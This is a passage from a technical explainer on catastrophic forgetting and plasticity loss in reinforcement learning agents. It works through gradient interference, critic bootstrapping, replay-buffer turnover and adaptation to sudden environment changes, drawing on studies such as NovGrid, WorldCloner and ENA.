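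For the imperfect cloning gap, $r_0 = 0.99$ and $r_1 = 0$, so waiting in $s_0$ pays almost as well as being in $s_1$. The chance of staying in $s_1$ falls gently from 1 to 0.95 as $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.975, then climbs steeply back to 1:

$$f_\theta = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{0.05\,\theta}{0.975} & \theta\le 0.975\\[4pt] 2\theta-1 & \theta>0.975\end{cases}$$

An agent that copies the best policy with an error of 0.05 starts at $\theta = 0.95$, where the value is 9.58. The slope there leads away from the optimum, so training lowers $\theta$ to 0.08. With an error of less than 0.025, the agent would have started on the other side of the dip, and training would have corrected the error.

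The agent's behaviour has almost reversed, but it has lost little reward, since the value at 0.08 is 9.93 out of a possible 10. Wołczyk and colleagues say the agent forgets how to move to $s_1$ and stay there. By their formula, however, it ends up staying in $s_1$ with probability 0.996, which is higher than at the start, and loses only the tendency to go there. The example therefore shows that a tiny copying error can send training in the wrong direction, but it illustrates lost skill less well than the other example does. Experiments on larger tasks are also needed to find out how often deep networks get stuck like this, because a policy with one adjustable number can't show that.

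### Why a lost skill comes back slowly

Once the arm gets the drawer open, it practises on cylinders again, but it may not recover quickly. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) explains why. In its example, an agent faces two situations, each with a different correct action, and earns 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. Each situation has its own weight, and the two share only a bias towards one action or the other. This shared bias gives the gradients for the two situations a cosine similarity of −0.5, whatever the values of the weights.

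Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of a correct choice in each situation. With very small steps, the first changes at the rate

$$\dot J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,\bigl[\,2J_1(1-J_1) - J_2(1-J_2)\,\bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets is what the agent gains from practice in that situation, and the second is what it loses from learning in the other. The loss exceeds the gain whenever $2J_1(1-J_1)$ is less than $J_2(1-J_2)$. Suppose the agent has nearly mastered one situation, with $J_1 = 0.95$, and is halfway through learning the other, with $J_2 = 0.5$. The two sides are then 0.095 and 0.25, so the nearly mastered skill gets worse even though the agent meets both situations equally often. This happens because a skill with $J$ near 0 or 1 produces only weak updates, which the updates from a half-learned skill can easily outweigh.

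The factor $J(1-J)$ also sets the speed of recovery. An agent that chooses correctly 1% of the time earns a reward on only 1% of its tries, and in this set-up it learns nothing from the rest. If a teacher supplied the correct answer every time, the factor would be $1-J$, and learning at that point would be about a hundred times faster. This is the same loop between behaviour and data, now acting through the choice of action. It slows recovery most for skills that have collapsed. The two-weight robot still goes right 54% of the time in the old situation, so it would relearn quickly once it returned there.

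In simulations that started from poor performance, a fifth of the on-policy runs almost stopped improving for a while. These stalls mostly disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own network or table, or when they kept the shared bias but took the data from random behaviour or supervised examples. So the stalls needed both interference and an agent learning from its own choices. With eight situations instead of two, there were more stalls, and each lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The agents were learning skills for the first time, so applying this result to lost skills is an inference, though the same equation governs both.

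### When the value estimates go wrong

Many agents have a second network, called a critic, that estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state, the same quantity that Lyft stored for its drivers. The policy network is then called the actor. After each action the training program computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which is positive when things turned out better than the critic's estimate. A positive $\delta$ makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. This gives an old skill a second way to disappear, because the critic's weights are shared across situations too.

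Suppose the gripper is around a cylinder, a state that the critic values at 0.8, and closing it leads to a state valued at 0.9. With no immediate reward and ignoring the discount, $\delta = 0.1$, so the update makes closing more likely. Then the arm spends a long time at a shut drawer, earning nothing, and the updates also lower the critic's estimates for other states, to 0.6 with the gripper around the cylinder and 0.5 after closing. Now $\delta = -0.1$, so when the arm next grips a cylinder correctly, the update makes that grip less likely. The actor may therefore keep its skill while the arm is at the drawer, then lose it by practising it. In *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents*, Marochko, Johard and Mazzara (2017) expected agents with two such networks to be especially vulnerable to forgetting, but the paper only plans an experiment and has no results.

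The critic also learns from its own estimates, since $V(s')$ is part of the target for $V(s)$. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Bengio and colleagues show how it can turn helpful overlap into harmful interference. For two states $x$ and $y$, the interference between their updates is

$$\rho_{x,y} = \delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla V(x)\cdot\nabla V(y)$$

States a moment apart usually look alike, so the dot product of the gradients of their value estimates is positive. An update that raises one estimate therefore raises the other too, which helps if the critic underestimates both states but does harm if it overestimates the second. Take six successive states with estimates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, no rewards and no discount. Every estimate that has a successor is 1 below its bootstrapped target, so one upward correction helps them all. With estimates 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are the same size but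 alternate in sign, so any correction helps about half the states and harms the rest. Such errors tend to shrink during training when the targets are fixed, but bootstrapped targets move with every update, so the errors can build on one another. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents scored much worse when their critics combined large gradient overlaps with frequent changes in the sign of the error. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that even a linear value function can fail to converge when it bootstraps from data that another policy collected.

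Bengio and colleagues also found that bootstrapping tends to produce networks with little interference. On Atari games, a bootstrapped update changed the error at neighbouring moments by less than a tenth as much as an update towards a fixed target did. Because learning about one state has little effect on others, such a network behaves rather like a lookup table and generalises poorly. Critics may therefore forget less through plain overlap than the two-weight robot example suggests. However, the evidence concerns states close together in time, and the robot's encounters with a shut drawer and a cylinder may be far apart.

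### When old experience leaves the replay buffer

A replay buffer weakens the loop between behaviour and data, but only until new experience replaces the old. An arm that stores ten experiences a second fills a buffer of a million in about 28 hours, so it loses half of its cylinder experience after 14 hours at the drawer and all of it after 28. From then on, the arm trains only on experience from the obstacle, like the two-weight robot. The forgetting may therefore start a day after the obstacle appeared, when people have stopped checking for it.

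*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports a delayed collapse of this kind in a small grid world. After part of the environment changed, an agent with a large first-in, first-out replay buffer could perform almost optimally for a while, then get worse quickly as samples from before the change dropped out of the buffer.

The order in which a replay buffer discards experiences matters more than its size. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) tested buffers that replace their contents at random, so that they always hold a uniform sample of everything the agent has experienced. Over 900 million frames, a buffer of 50 million did about as well as one of 450 million. Forgetting occurred only with the smallest buffer, which kept roughly one experience in 200, and it was slight.

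A uniform sample has the opposite weakness, since new experience is slow to show up in it. Bagus and Gepperth changed their line-following robot's track every 50,000 steps. Five thousand steps after the first change, only about 9% of a uniform sample would come from the new track, and they found that replay struggled to adjust to new tracks. Old experience can also be out of date. In the grid world, the agent didn't adapt fully even with a buffer large enough to hold all 1.8 million samples, probably because it kept replaying old experience of the part that had changed.

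## How much do agents lose, and what decides the amount?

In published experiments, agents have lost anything from none of an old skill to all of it. The usual measure compares an agent's success rate on a task just after learning it with its success rate at the end of all training. If a robot arm grips 95 cylinders out of 100 before its time at the drawer and 20 out of 100 afterwards, it has lost 75 percentage points. For a series of $T$ tasks, researchers often report the average change, called backward transfer:

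$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\bigr)$$

Here $R_{j,i}$ is the success rate on task $i$ after training on task $j$. A score of −1 means the agent learned every earlier task perfectly and then lost them all. An agent that learns poorly can appear to forget little, because it can't lose a skill it never learned.

### Forgetting within a single game

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) looked for forgetting within single video games, whereas earlier researchers had looked for it between tasks, such as one game and the next. Their agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps, but stopped improving at a score of about 6,600. They copied the agent and started the copy from the place where the original had got stuck. The copy reached as many as 14,500 points.

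The original agent's replay buffer already held experience from beyond the point where it got stuck, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. The original couldn't learn from that experience without getting worse at the earlier part of the game, whereas the copy had its own weights and never had to play the earlier part.

Copies made in this way improved on the original in 75% of the full set of Atari games, with a median gain of 25%. Training the original for twice as long gave a median gain of only 3.3%, and an agent with double the network capacity gained 7.4%.

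Fedus and colleagues also divided four games into segments by score, trained on one segment and measured the error of the value estimates in the others. In *Pong*, training on almost any segment reduced the error everywhere. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the error in the other four. In *Breakout*, training on later segments did more harm to earlier ones than the reverse. These experiments show how far interference holds an agent back, but not how much of a finished skill the agent loses.

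### Fine-tuning without protection

In 2024, Wołczyk and colleagues measured that loss by fine-tuning trained agents without any method for preserving old behaviour. In two games they used PPO, a common on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For a simulated robot arm they used SAC, which learns from a replay buffer.

The largest network played the dungeon game NetHack. It had 33 million weights and scored about 5,200 points after learning to imitate a rule-based bot. After plain fine-tuning, it averaged 647 points over 1,000 games, a loss of 88%. An agent that had the same kind of training but started from random weights, without learning from the bot, scored slightly higher, at 776.

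Some of that loss may not be due to interference. The plain runs included a small bonus for varied actions, which can make a well-trained policy more random. Wołczyk and colleagues switched the bonus off in the runs that used protective methods, the best of which passed 10,000 points. The reward also encouraged the agent to drop some skills. One branch of the dungeon contains a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, which unlocks equipment that the player needs much later but gives no immediate reward, so the agent turned to behaviour that was rewarded sooner.

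In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the base policy had learned the game only from Room 7 onwards, and fine-tuning started from the first room. Wołczyk and colleagues kept testing the agent in Room 7 while it learned the earlier rooms. Its success rate there dropped considerably. The rate began to rise after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 by itself, but didn't return to the base policy's level. The agent kept some of its general ability to explore, since it quickly left the first room, which it had never seen.

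The robot arm had to do four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The base policy could do the last two every time but neither of the first two. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success at the last job had fallen to zero. The network still gave a high probability to the correct actions in some positions, but wrong actions in one part of a job are enough to make the whole job fail. By 500,000 steps, it no longer gave the correct actions a high probability in those positions either. The arm later relearned the job in a different way, and over the whole of training it did about as well as an arm trained from scratch.

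Each job had its own output layer in the network. Practice with the hammer did not change the last job's output layer, so the early damage must have come from changes to the layers that all four jobs shared.

Wołczyk and colleagues then moved the two known jobs to the start of the sequence. The arm practised them from the first step and didn't forget them. This is good evidence that the loss came from a lack of practice, not from fine-tuning as such.

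### Four ways to park a car

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO agent to park a simulated car in spaces perpendicular to the road, at diagonals of 25° and 50°, and parallel to the road. The agent trained for 500,000 steps on each kind of space in turn. Its success at each kind fell as soon as it started on the next, although the researchers had expected one agent to learn all four easily because only the angle of the spaces changes.

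In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two more agents. One used SAC. The other, Drama, learns a world model (a network that predicts what the environment will do next) and then trains a PPO policy on experience simulated by that model. They gave each agent 30 test attempts every 10,000 steps.

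PPO's backward transfer was −0.904, so by the end it had lost an average of 90 percentage points on the first three kinds of parking. Drama's skill at perpendicular parking also fell sharply after the first switch. Its world model did not prevent this, even though a car's steering works the same way in every car park. The policy that Drama trains inside the model is still specific to the task, and it forgets like any other PPO policy.

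SAC kept its skill at perpendicular parking for much longer. Its replay buffer held a million samples and discarded the oldest first, so the share of perpendicular parking in the buffer follows from the schedule:

| Training step | Current task | Buffer from perpendicular parking |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | perpendicular ends | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 25° diagonal ends | 50% |
| 1,250,000 | halfway through 50° diagonal | 25% |
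| 1,500,000 | 50° diagonal ends | 0% |

SAC's success began to fall around step 1.25 million, when a quarter of the buffer still came from the old task. The grid-world agent showed the same kind of delayed loss.

All three agents had enough capacity for the four tasks. When Nolle and colleagues picked the task at random for each attempt, every agent did about as well on each task as an agent trained on that task alone. McCloskey and Cohen found the same in 1989 with their lists of word pairs.

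The schedule is harsher than most real cars would face. The simulated car parks in one kind of space for 500,000 steps and never trains on that kind again, while a real car might park in several kinds in a week. But a robot moved to a new production line could go months without doing its old work. The arms and cars in all these experiments are simulated, partly because a simulator makes it easy to retest an old skill hundreds of times. The results show how severe forgetting can be, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many percentage points a physical machine would lose.

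### Does a replay buffer make an algorithm safer?

Nolle and colleagues conclude from the 2026 study that algorithms with a replay buffer are more robust to forgetting, but other results seem to contradict this. *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, by Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues (AAAI 2025), reports training PPO and SAC on five robot-arm tasks, with a million steps on each and 20 runs. With no protection against forgetting, PPO lost 27 percentage points on average and SAC lost 76.

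This is partly the blind spot in the measure. PPO's average success at the end was 16%, and SAC's was 21%. If all these figures are averages over the same five tasks, adding the loss back to the final result shows what each agent had achieved just after learning each task:

- PPO had reached about 44% (0.164 + 0.271) and lost 62% of it.
- SAC had reached about 98% (0.212 + 0.764) and lost 78% of it.

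SAC therefore learned far more and still finished slightly ahead. But it also lost a larger share of what it had learned, so some of the conflict remains.

The size of the buffer could explain the rest. Dziarmaga and colleagues don't report it, but if the buffer discarded the oldest samples first, even one that held a million would have nothing left from the first four tasks after five million steps. The arm that lost its last job within 100,000 steps also used SAC, with a buffer that held only 100,000 samples and, in the plain runs, started with none from the old jobs. SAC seems to protect an old skill for as long as it has old experience to learn from, which depends on how the operator sets it up.

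Other 2026 papers also found heavy losses with PPO. In *NeuroSynth* (2026), a PPO agent kept none of its success at a second task after learning a third, across six runs. The paper promotes a different method and used PPO as the baseline, so there was little reason to tune the PPO agent for memory. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found a tradeoff that matters for machines that can do damage. Algorithms that limit safety violations caused fewer violations but forgot more than algorithms that try to preserve old skills.

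### More time away, less benefit from old skills

In AppleRetrieval, agents forgot more when the apple was further away. Wołczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect in the robot arm by placing between one and four unfamiliar jobs before the two that it already knew. They measured how much the old training still helped, using

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A$ is the arm's average success at a known job over the whole of fine-tuning and $A_0$ is the same average for an arm that starts from nothing. A score of 1 means that the arm did the job perfectly throughout, and 0 means that the old training gave no benefit.

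| New jobs placed first | Pushing around a wall | Pulling out the peg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The figures fall as the number of new jobs grows, but they are uncertain. The range for the first entry is −0.19 to 0.43. The drop from a perfect score to the first row is much clearer than the drop from the first row to the last. One unfamiliar job removed most of the benefit, but the best protective method kept both scores above 0.9 in every version.

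### Are similar tasks safer?

In theory, greater similarity between the old and new tasks does not always reduce forgetting. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studied small two-layer networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of other networks, called teachers, with one teacher per task. When the tasks depended on similar features, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.

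A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network with a linear output sets the force that an arm applies, and has learned to pull with a force $y$ in the old situation. The input vectors for the old and new situations both have length 1, and their dot product is $c$. With $c=0$ the two situations share nothing, and with $c=1$ they are identical. Before any new training, the network pulls with force $cy$ in the new situation. If the correct force there is $y'$, training has to change the output by $y'-cy$, and a share $c$ of that change spills over:

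$$\text{error in the old situation} = c\,(y' - c\,y)$$

If both situations need the same force, so that $y'=y$, the error is $c(1-c)y$. This is zero when the situations are unrelated ($c=0$), because learning in the new one doesn't change the force in the old one, and when they are identical ($c=1$), because the network has nothing to learn. The error is largest at $c=1/2$.

Now suppose that the new situation needs a push of the same strength, so that $y'=-y$. The size of the error is then $c(1+c)y$, which keeps growing as the situations become more alike. For a force of 10 newtons:

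| Overlap $c$ | Error if both need a pull | Error if the new one needs a push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 N | 0 N |
| 0.25 | 1.9 N | 3.1 N |
| 0.5 | 2.5 N | 7.5 N |
| 0.75 | 1.9 N | 13.1 N |
| 1 | 0 N | 20 N |

Two tasks can therefore be similar in how they look but not in the responses they need, or the reverse, and a single similarity score doesn't distinguish these cases. Lee, Goldt and Saxe varied the two kinds of similarity separately and found that they interact in complicated ways. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) also separates them, for the same reason, in a linear model.

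Wołczyk and colleagues summarise two papers by Evron and colleagues on linear models. The first also found that forgetting is worst at intermediate task similarity when the learner sees a task once, but worst at high similarity when it returns to the tasks repeatedly. The second suggests that the peak at intermediate similarity depends on the model having far more weights than it needs to fit the data. Without that surplus, forgetting grows as the tasks become more different.

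These results come from supervised learning, and the few tests in reinforcement learning don't clearly show that forgetting is worst at intermediate differences. Wołczyk and colleagues gave their arm the same two jobs twice, first with a constant added to every observation and then in the familiar form. With a shift of 0.01 the arm forgot nothing, with 0.1 it forgot some of its skill, and with 1 or 10 it forgot everything. One likely reason is that an agent's own behaviour determines how soon it returns to familiar situations. The old policy still works under a tiny shift, so the arm soon reaches the familiar jobs, but a large shift keeps it on the altered jobs for a long time.

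The parking tasks also suggest that how similar two tasks look to a person is a poor guide to how much an agent will forget. Turning the spaces by 25° was enough to make a PPO agent lose its skill at perpendicular parking. To find out why, Nolle and colleagues (2025) estimated which weights mattered most for each task. Agents trained on a single task relied on different first-layer weights depending on the task. The agent trained on all four tasks in turn kept relying mostly on the weights that had mattered for perpendicular parking. It seems to have reused old weights for each new task instead of finding separate ones, which reduces how much it has to learn but increases interference between tasks.

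In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, posted online in 2026, Graham (2023) tested directly whether the similarity between two tasks affects forgetting. An agent learned the shortest route across a map of connected points, practised on an altered map and then returned to the first. Over a hundred trials at each of three map sizes, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone. On the two smaller maps, average forgetting was high for the most similar pairs of maps and again for quite different ones, roughly the reverse of a peak at intermediate similarity.

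Those averages are weak evidence, because few pairs of maps fell at either extreme. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that found a shorter route would count as having forgotten. The agent used a lookup table, not a neural network. A table normally stores each situation separately, but the second map reused the first map's labels, so training on it overwrote the first map's entries. The thesis therefore doesn't show whether similarity matters when a network shares weights between situations with different labels.

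### Does a larger network forget less?

Some studies of supervised learning have found that larger networks forget less. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this on their robot arm, using networks with two, three or four layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units each, and found no clear relation between size and forgetting. Networks with three layers recovered fairly quickly, but even their performance on the known jobs first dropped to zero.

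In the Atari results, too, extra capacity helped only a little. In the parking tests, the original networks were already large enough for all four skills. But all these networks are small by current standards. The largest, which plays NetHack, has 33 million weights, so the results can't be extended to language or robot models with billions.

### When an agent stops being able to learn

A network can also get worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity (Dohare et al., *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). An arm with this problem may still pick up cylinders as well as before, but it can't learn to open the drawer however long it practises.

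Putting the cylinder back on the table can reveal forgetting, but not loss of plasticity. To test for a loss of plasticity, an operator trains the old network and a new one on the same unfamiliar task and compares how fast they improve. The arm with four jobs had lost its skills, but it improved about as fast as an arm with a new network, which suggests it kept most of its ability to learn. Anything useful it retained from earlier training could have hidden a small decline.

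The parking agents may have lost some plasticity. When Nolle and colleagues reversed the task order in 2025 and began with parallel parking, the PPO agent failed to learn any of the four tasks. In the 2026 study, all three kinds of agent did worse on the later tasks in this order than in the original one. This resembles primacy bias, in which an agent fits its early experience too closely and then learns less from later experience. *AltNet* (2025) treats primacy bias as one form of plasticity loss.

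But the reward for parallel parking was also flawed. The agent was rewarded for matching a target heading, so a car facing the wrong way along the kerb had to turn around even though it could have parked as it was. Even with twice the training and no other tasks to learn, a PPO agent succeeded only about 60% of the time. The reversed order therefore began with a task the agent couldn't learn properly, which may have done more harm than the order itself.

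Nobody has established exactly what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* says that this makes the loss hard to measure directly, so it uses an agent's performance as a sign of it. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two mechanisms, one of which is that gradients weaken over time, so new experience changes the network less. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that plasticity loss in PPO depends significantly on how much the policy's actions vary around its preferred one.

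Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three simulated movement tasks and added controlled errors to their observations and actions. This noise could speed up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but help the network stay adaptable on easier ones. The loss was most pronounced early in training. In the hardest and noisiest conditions, the agents failed mainly because the learning of their value estimates became unstable, rather than because they lost plasticity.

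## What happens when the environment changes suddenly?

An environment can change without looking any different. If a door's lock is replaced but the door looks the same, an agent that always fetches the yellow key gets no warning until the key fails to turn. Researchers who study sudden, unannounced changes like this mostly measure how fast an agent recovers. They less often check whether it could still open the door if the original lock were restored.

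### Changing a grid world without warning

NovGrid (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is software that introduces sudden changes into MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In a typical world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. MiniGrid rebuilds the grid at the start of each episode, or attempt at the task. The experimenter picks an episode, and from then on NovGrid builds a different grid in which, for example, only the blue key opens the door. The agent receives no signal that anything has changed, and its observation format, list of actions and reward stay the same.

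NovGrid includes 11 ready-made changes. Some affect objects. For example, a door may need two keys instead of one, or lava that used to end the episode may become harmless. Others affect the agent's actions. A step forward may cover two squares, picking something up may take two commands, or carrying an object may slow the agent down.

Balloch and colleagues also sort changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A barrier makes the solution longer, for example when the door needs a second key. A shortcut makes it shorter, for example when the door no longer needs a key. A delta leaves it about the same length, for example when a different key opens the door.

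NovGrid has four measures of how an agent responds:

- Resilience is the old policy's score in the changed world before any further learning, minus the score of an agent that acts at random.
- One-shot adaptive performance is the score after one episode of further learning.
- Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the agent takes to reach a stable score.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is that stable score, again compared with a random agent's.

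Balloch and colleagues applied these measures to a PPO agent in a six-by-six grid with two keys, where a perfect score would be close to 1 and a random agent scored 0. After 500,000 steps, they changed which key worked. The agent's resilience was 0.05, so its old policy was almost useless. The agent scored 0.22 after one more episode and took about 300,000 steps to level off at 0.8, below its earlier level.

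### How WorldCloner revises its rules

The PPO agent could learn about the new lock only through repeated attempts in the changed world. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, a system meant to reduce the number of attempts. It combines a PPO policy with a world model made of explicit rules instead of a neural network.

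Each rule lists the states where it applies, an action and the change that follows. For example, if the agent is at the locked door with the yellow key and chooses "unlock", the door unlocks. The program builds these rules during the original training by checking each step against the rules it already has. If "forward" moves the agent one square in a part of the grid that the rule doesn't cover, the program widens the rule's range. If the agent walks into a wall and doesn't move, the program splits the range to exclude that position and adds a new rule for it.

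After training, WorldCloner stops updating both the policy and the rules. When someone changes the lock, it adapts as follows:

1. The agent carries the yellow key to the door and tries to unlock it. The rule predicts that the door will unlock, but nothing happens.
2. If the same rule fails twice in a row, the program treats this as a novelty and switches learning back on. Repeated failed predictions in the same state have the same effect.
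3. The program deletes the broken rule and adds one stating that the yellow key does nothing. It needs only one observation to make this revision.
4. The program uses the revised rules to simulate more attempts. In these, the agent keeps reaching the door and failing to open it, so the policy becomes less likely to go there and tries other things.
5. The agent eventually tries the blue key in the real grid, and the door opens. The program adds a rule for this, and the policy can then practise the whole new route in simulation.

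The policy trains on 60% real and 40% simulated experience. With more simulation than that, it didn't fully recover.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2, which has a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on simulated experience. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
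|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | did not adapt | 83,000 |

WorldCloner needed fewer real steps than PPO in every case. DreamerV2 adapted to the new key with the fewest real steps, but it used 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.63 million.

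DreamerV2 never discovered that the lava had become harmless, even after 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its policy avoided lava and never collected the experience that would have corrected the model. WorldCloner, too, can check a rule only where the agent goes. WorldCloner and PPO found the shortcut because their actions varied slightly, but both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

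These results come from only three runs per agent, and both WorldCloner and DreamerV2 adapted at widely varying speeds from run to run. WorldCloner's rule learner had an advantage because it received facts such as each object's colour and position directly. The grid worlds are deterministic, so two failed predictions are strong evidence of a change. In a noisy world, two failures could happen by chance, which is why other researchers use statistical detectors.

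When the lock changes, WorldCloner keeps its rules about walls and movement but deletes the rule about the yellow key. Its policy is still an ordinary neural network, so new training can interfere with what it learned earlier. If the old lock came back, the agent would probably have to learn the rule about the yellow key again.

### Which agents adapt fastest?

An agent can't adapt to a change it never encounters, so how it explores matters. The doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared plain PPO with ten versions, each with a different exploration method. The agents faced four changes in grid worlds and one in a simulated walking robot, whose thigh doubled in length.

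The most consistent methods either added randomness or rewarded variety. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights, and RE3 rewards the agent for visiting a wide range of states. When harmless lava became deadly, plain PPO took an average of 2.56 million steps to adapt, NoisyNets took 0.96 million and RE3 took 0.90 million. ICM, which rewards an agent when its actions have surprising results, took 7.58 million. Balloch suggests that ICM may steer agents away from novelty that their actions didn't cause.

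The best method also depended on the kind of environment. On the walking robot, NoisyNets took 1.69 million steps to adapt and plain PPO took 3.4 million, but RE3 was slower than both at 4.32 million. Balloch argues that random noise helps the robot because a slightly different joint movement may be close to the new best one, while in a grid world the correct new action may be nothing like the old one.

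These averages leave out runs that failed to learn either the original task or the changed one, so a method that often fails can still look fast. Adaptation time is also a poor measure when the change opens a shortcut. When deadly lava became harmless, ICM and another method, GIRL, tied for the fastest adaptation at about 20,500 steps, yet Balloch reports that neither found the shortcut consistently. The old route still worked, so these agents probably scored well enough to count as adapted without learning anything new.

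Balloch also changed which stored experience an agent learns from. The method, DOPS, builds on a later version of Dreamer. It trains the world model mainly on experience that is new or that the model predicts badly. It trains the value estimates on cases with large errors and the policy on cases with small ones, because large value errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. When the walking robot's thigh became shorter, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as Dreamer with uniform sampling, and about as fast as Curious Replay, an existing method that also favours new and badly predicted experience.

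### Putting the old conditions back

An agent can recover quickly from a change and still lose its old skills. Suppose a door that used to need a yellow key now needs a blue one. Two agents could learn to use the blue key equally quickly, while only one of them could still open a door that needs the yellow key. NovGrid's measures can't distinguish these agents because, as Balloch and colleagues explain, agents are scored only in the changed world. Scoring them this way is reasonable if the old conditions are gone for good, but not if they might return.

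An A-B-A test can show how a sudden change affects an agent's old skills. The experimenter trains an agent in the old conditions (A) and records its score, then introduces an obstacle (B) and lets the agent learn to get past it. The experimenter then restores the old conditions (A), which for the robot arm means putting the cylinder back on the table. Testing the agent with learning switched off shows how much of the old skill it has kept, and switching learning back on shows how quickly it regains the rest.

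NovGrid could support this test with little extra work. One of its changes makes deadly lava harmless and another does the reverse, so applying both in turn to the same agent's world would restore the original. The WorldCloner experiments trained separate agents for each change. Balloch's thesis examines what a world model retains by comparing the model's internal representations of concepts, such as whether a mug is in a microwave, before and after adaptation. However, a model could keep such a representation while the policy lost the skill that depends on it.

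A low score in the last stage can result from missing information rather than interference. The agent can observe whether a cylinder is on the table or in a drawer, so one policy can handle both. It can't observe a change of lock, just as it can't observe a drawer's stiffness, so it needs either its recent history as an input or a separate policy for each lock and some way to choose between them.

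### The Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026) store separate policies for different physical conditions. Their Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent (ENA) keeps a population of small neural networks. It tests them, keeps the best and replaces most of the others with altered copies, combinations or new random networks. It searches harder when its performance drops. ENA also saves frozen copies of successful policies so later learning can't alter them.

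ENA indexes each saved policy by the physics in which it worked. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ENA builds a simple model of how the cart and pole respond to each push. If the model's errors grow, ENA checks whether the model still fits the next 50 steps. If it doesn't, ENA looks for a stored model that does, and creates a new one if it finds none. This method failed on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, so for that task ENA resets the robot after every episode, runs a fixed 64-step sequence of movements and compares the robot's response with its earlier responses.

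During testing, ENA uses these measurements and the returns it receives to estimate which physics applies. It then runs the stored policy with the highest expected return.

Vicco Zarate and Vicco compared ENA with PPO, SAC and DQN (an agent that learns action values from a replay buffer). In CartPole, each agent trained in conditions named after Mars, Jupiter and Earth, whose gravity and poles differed. In HalfCheetah, it trained in a headwind, then on rough ground in stronger gravity, then on a slippery floor in weak gravity. The agents received no notice of the changes. After training, the researchers froze the networks and tested the agents in all of these conditions and two new ones.

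The table shows each agent's average return at the end of training in a condition, followed by its return in the later test. CartPole figures are averages over 50 runs, and the maximum return is 500. HalfCheetah figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Agent | CartPole, Jupiter | HalfCheetah, headwind | HalfCheetah, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 498 → 22 | 4,543 → 2,208 | 4,793 → 1,302 |
| SAC | 493 → 52 | 8,635 → 4,353 | 7,544 → 1,301 |
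| DQN | 404 → 75 | not tested | not tested |
| ENA | 468 → 461 | 1,805 → 2,000 | 2,133 → 2,417 |

PPO lost almost all of its skill on Jupiter. Its final score there was 22, below the 34 that a random agent scored in another part of the study. PPO, SAC and DQN had all learned Mars first, yet they still did about as well there as at the end of their Mars training. They may never have lost that skill, or training on Earth may have restored it. It's unclear which happened because the agents weren't retested on Mars between the Jupiter and Earth stages.

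ENA kept its skills much better, but in HalfCheetah it had learned less to begin with. In the headwind, SAC forgot half of what it had learned and still scored more than twice as much as ENA. ENA's apparent improvement after training is mostly an artefact, because its scores at the end of each stage include attempts by unsaved networks, while the later test used only saved ones.

Saving policies wasn't enough by itself. In a separate CartPole experiment with 30 runs, the full ENA succeeded in 83% of test episodes. A version that didn't detect the physics succeeded in 59%, and one that saved no policies succeeded in 63%. How ENA chose a saved policy also mattered. When it identified the physics but used the policy with the best stored score, it succeeded in only 59% of episodes.

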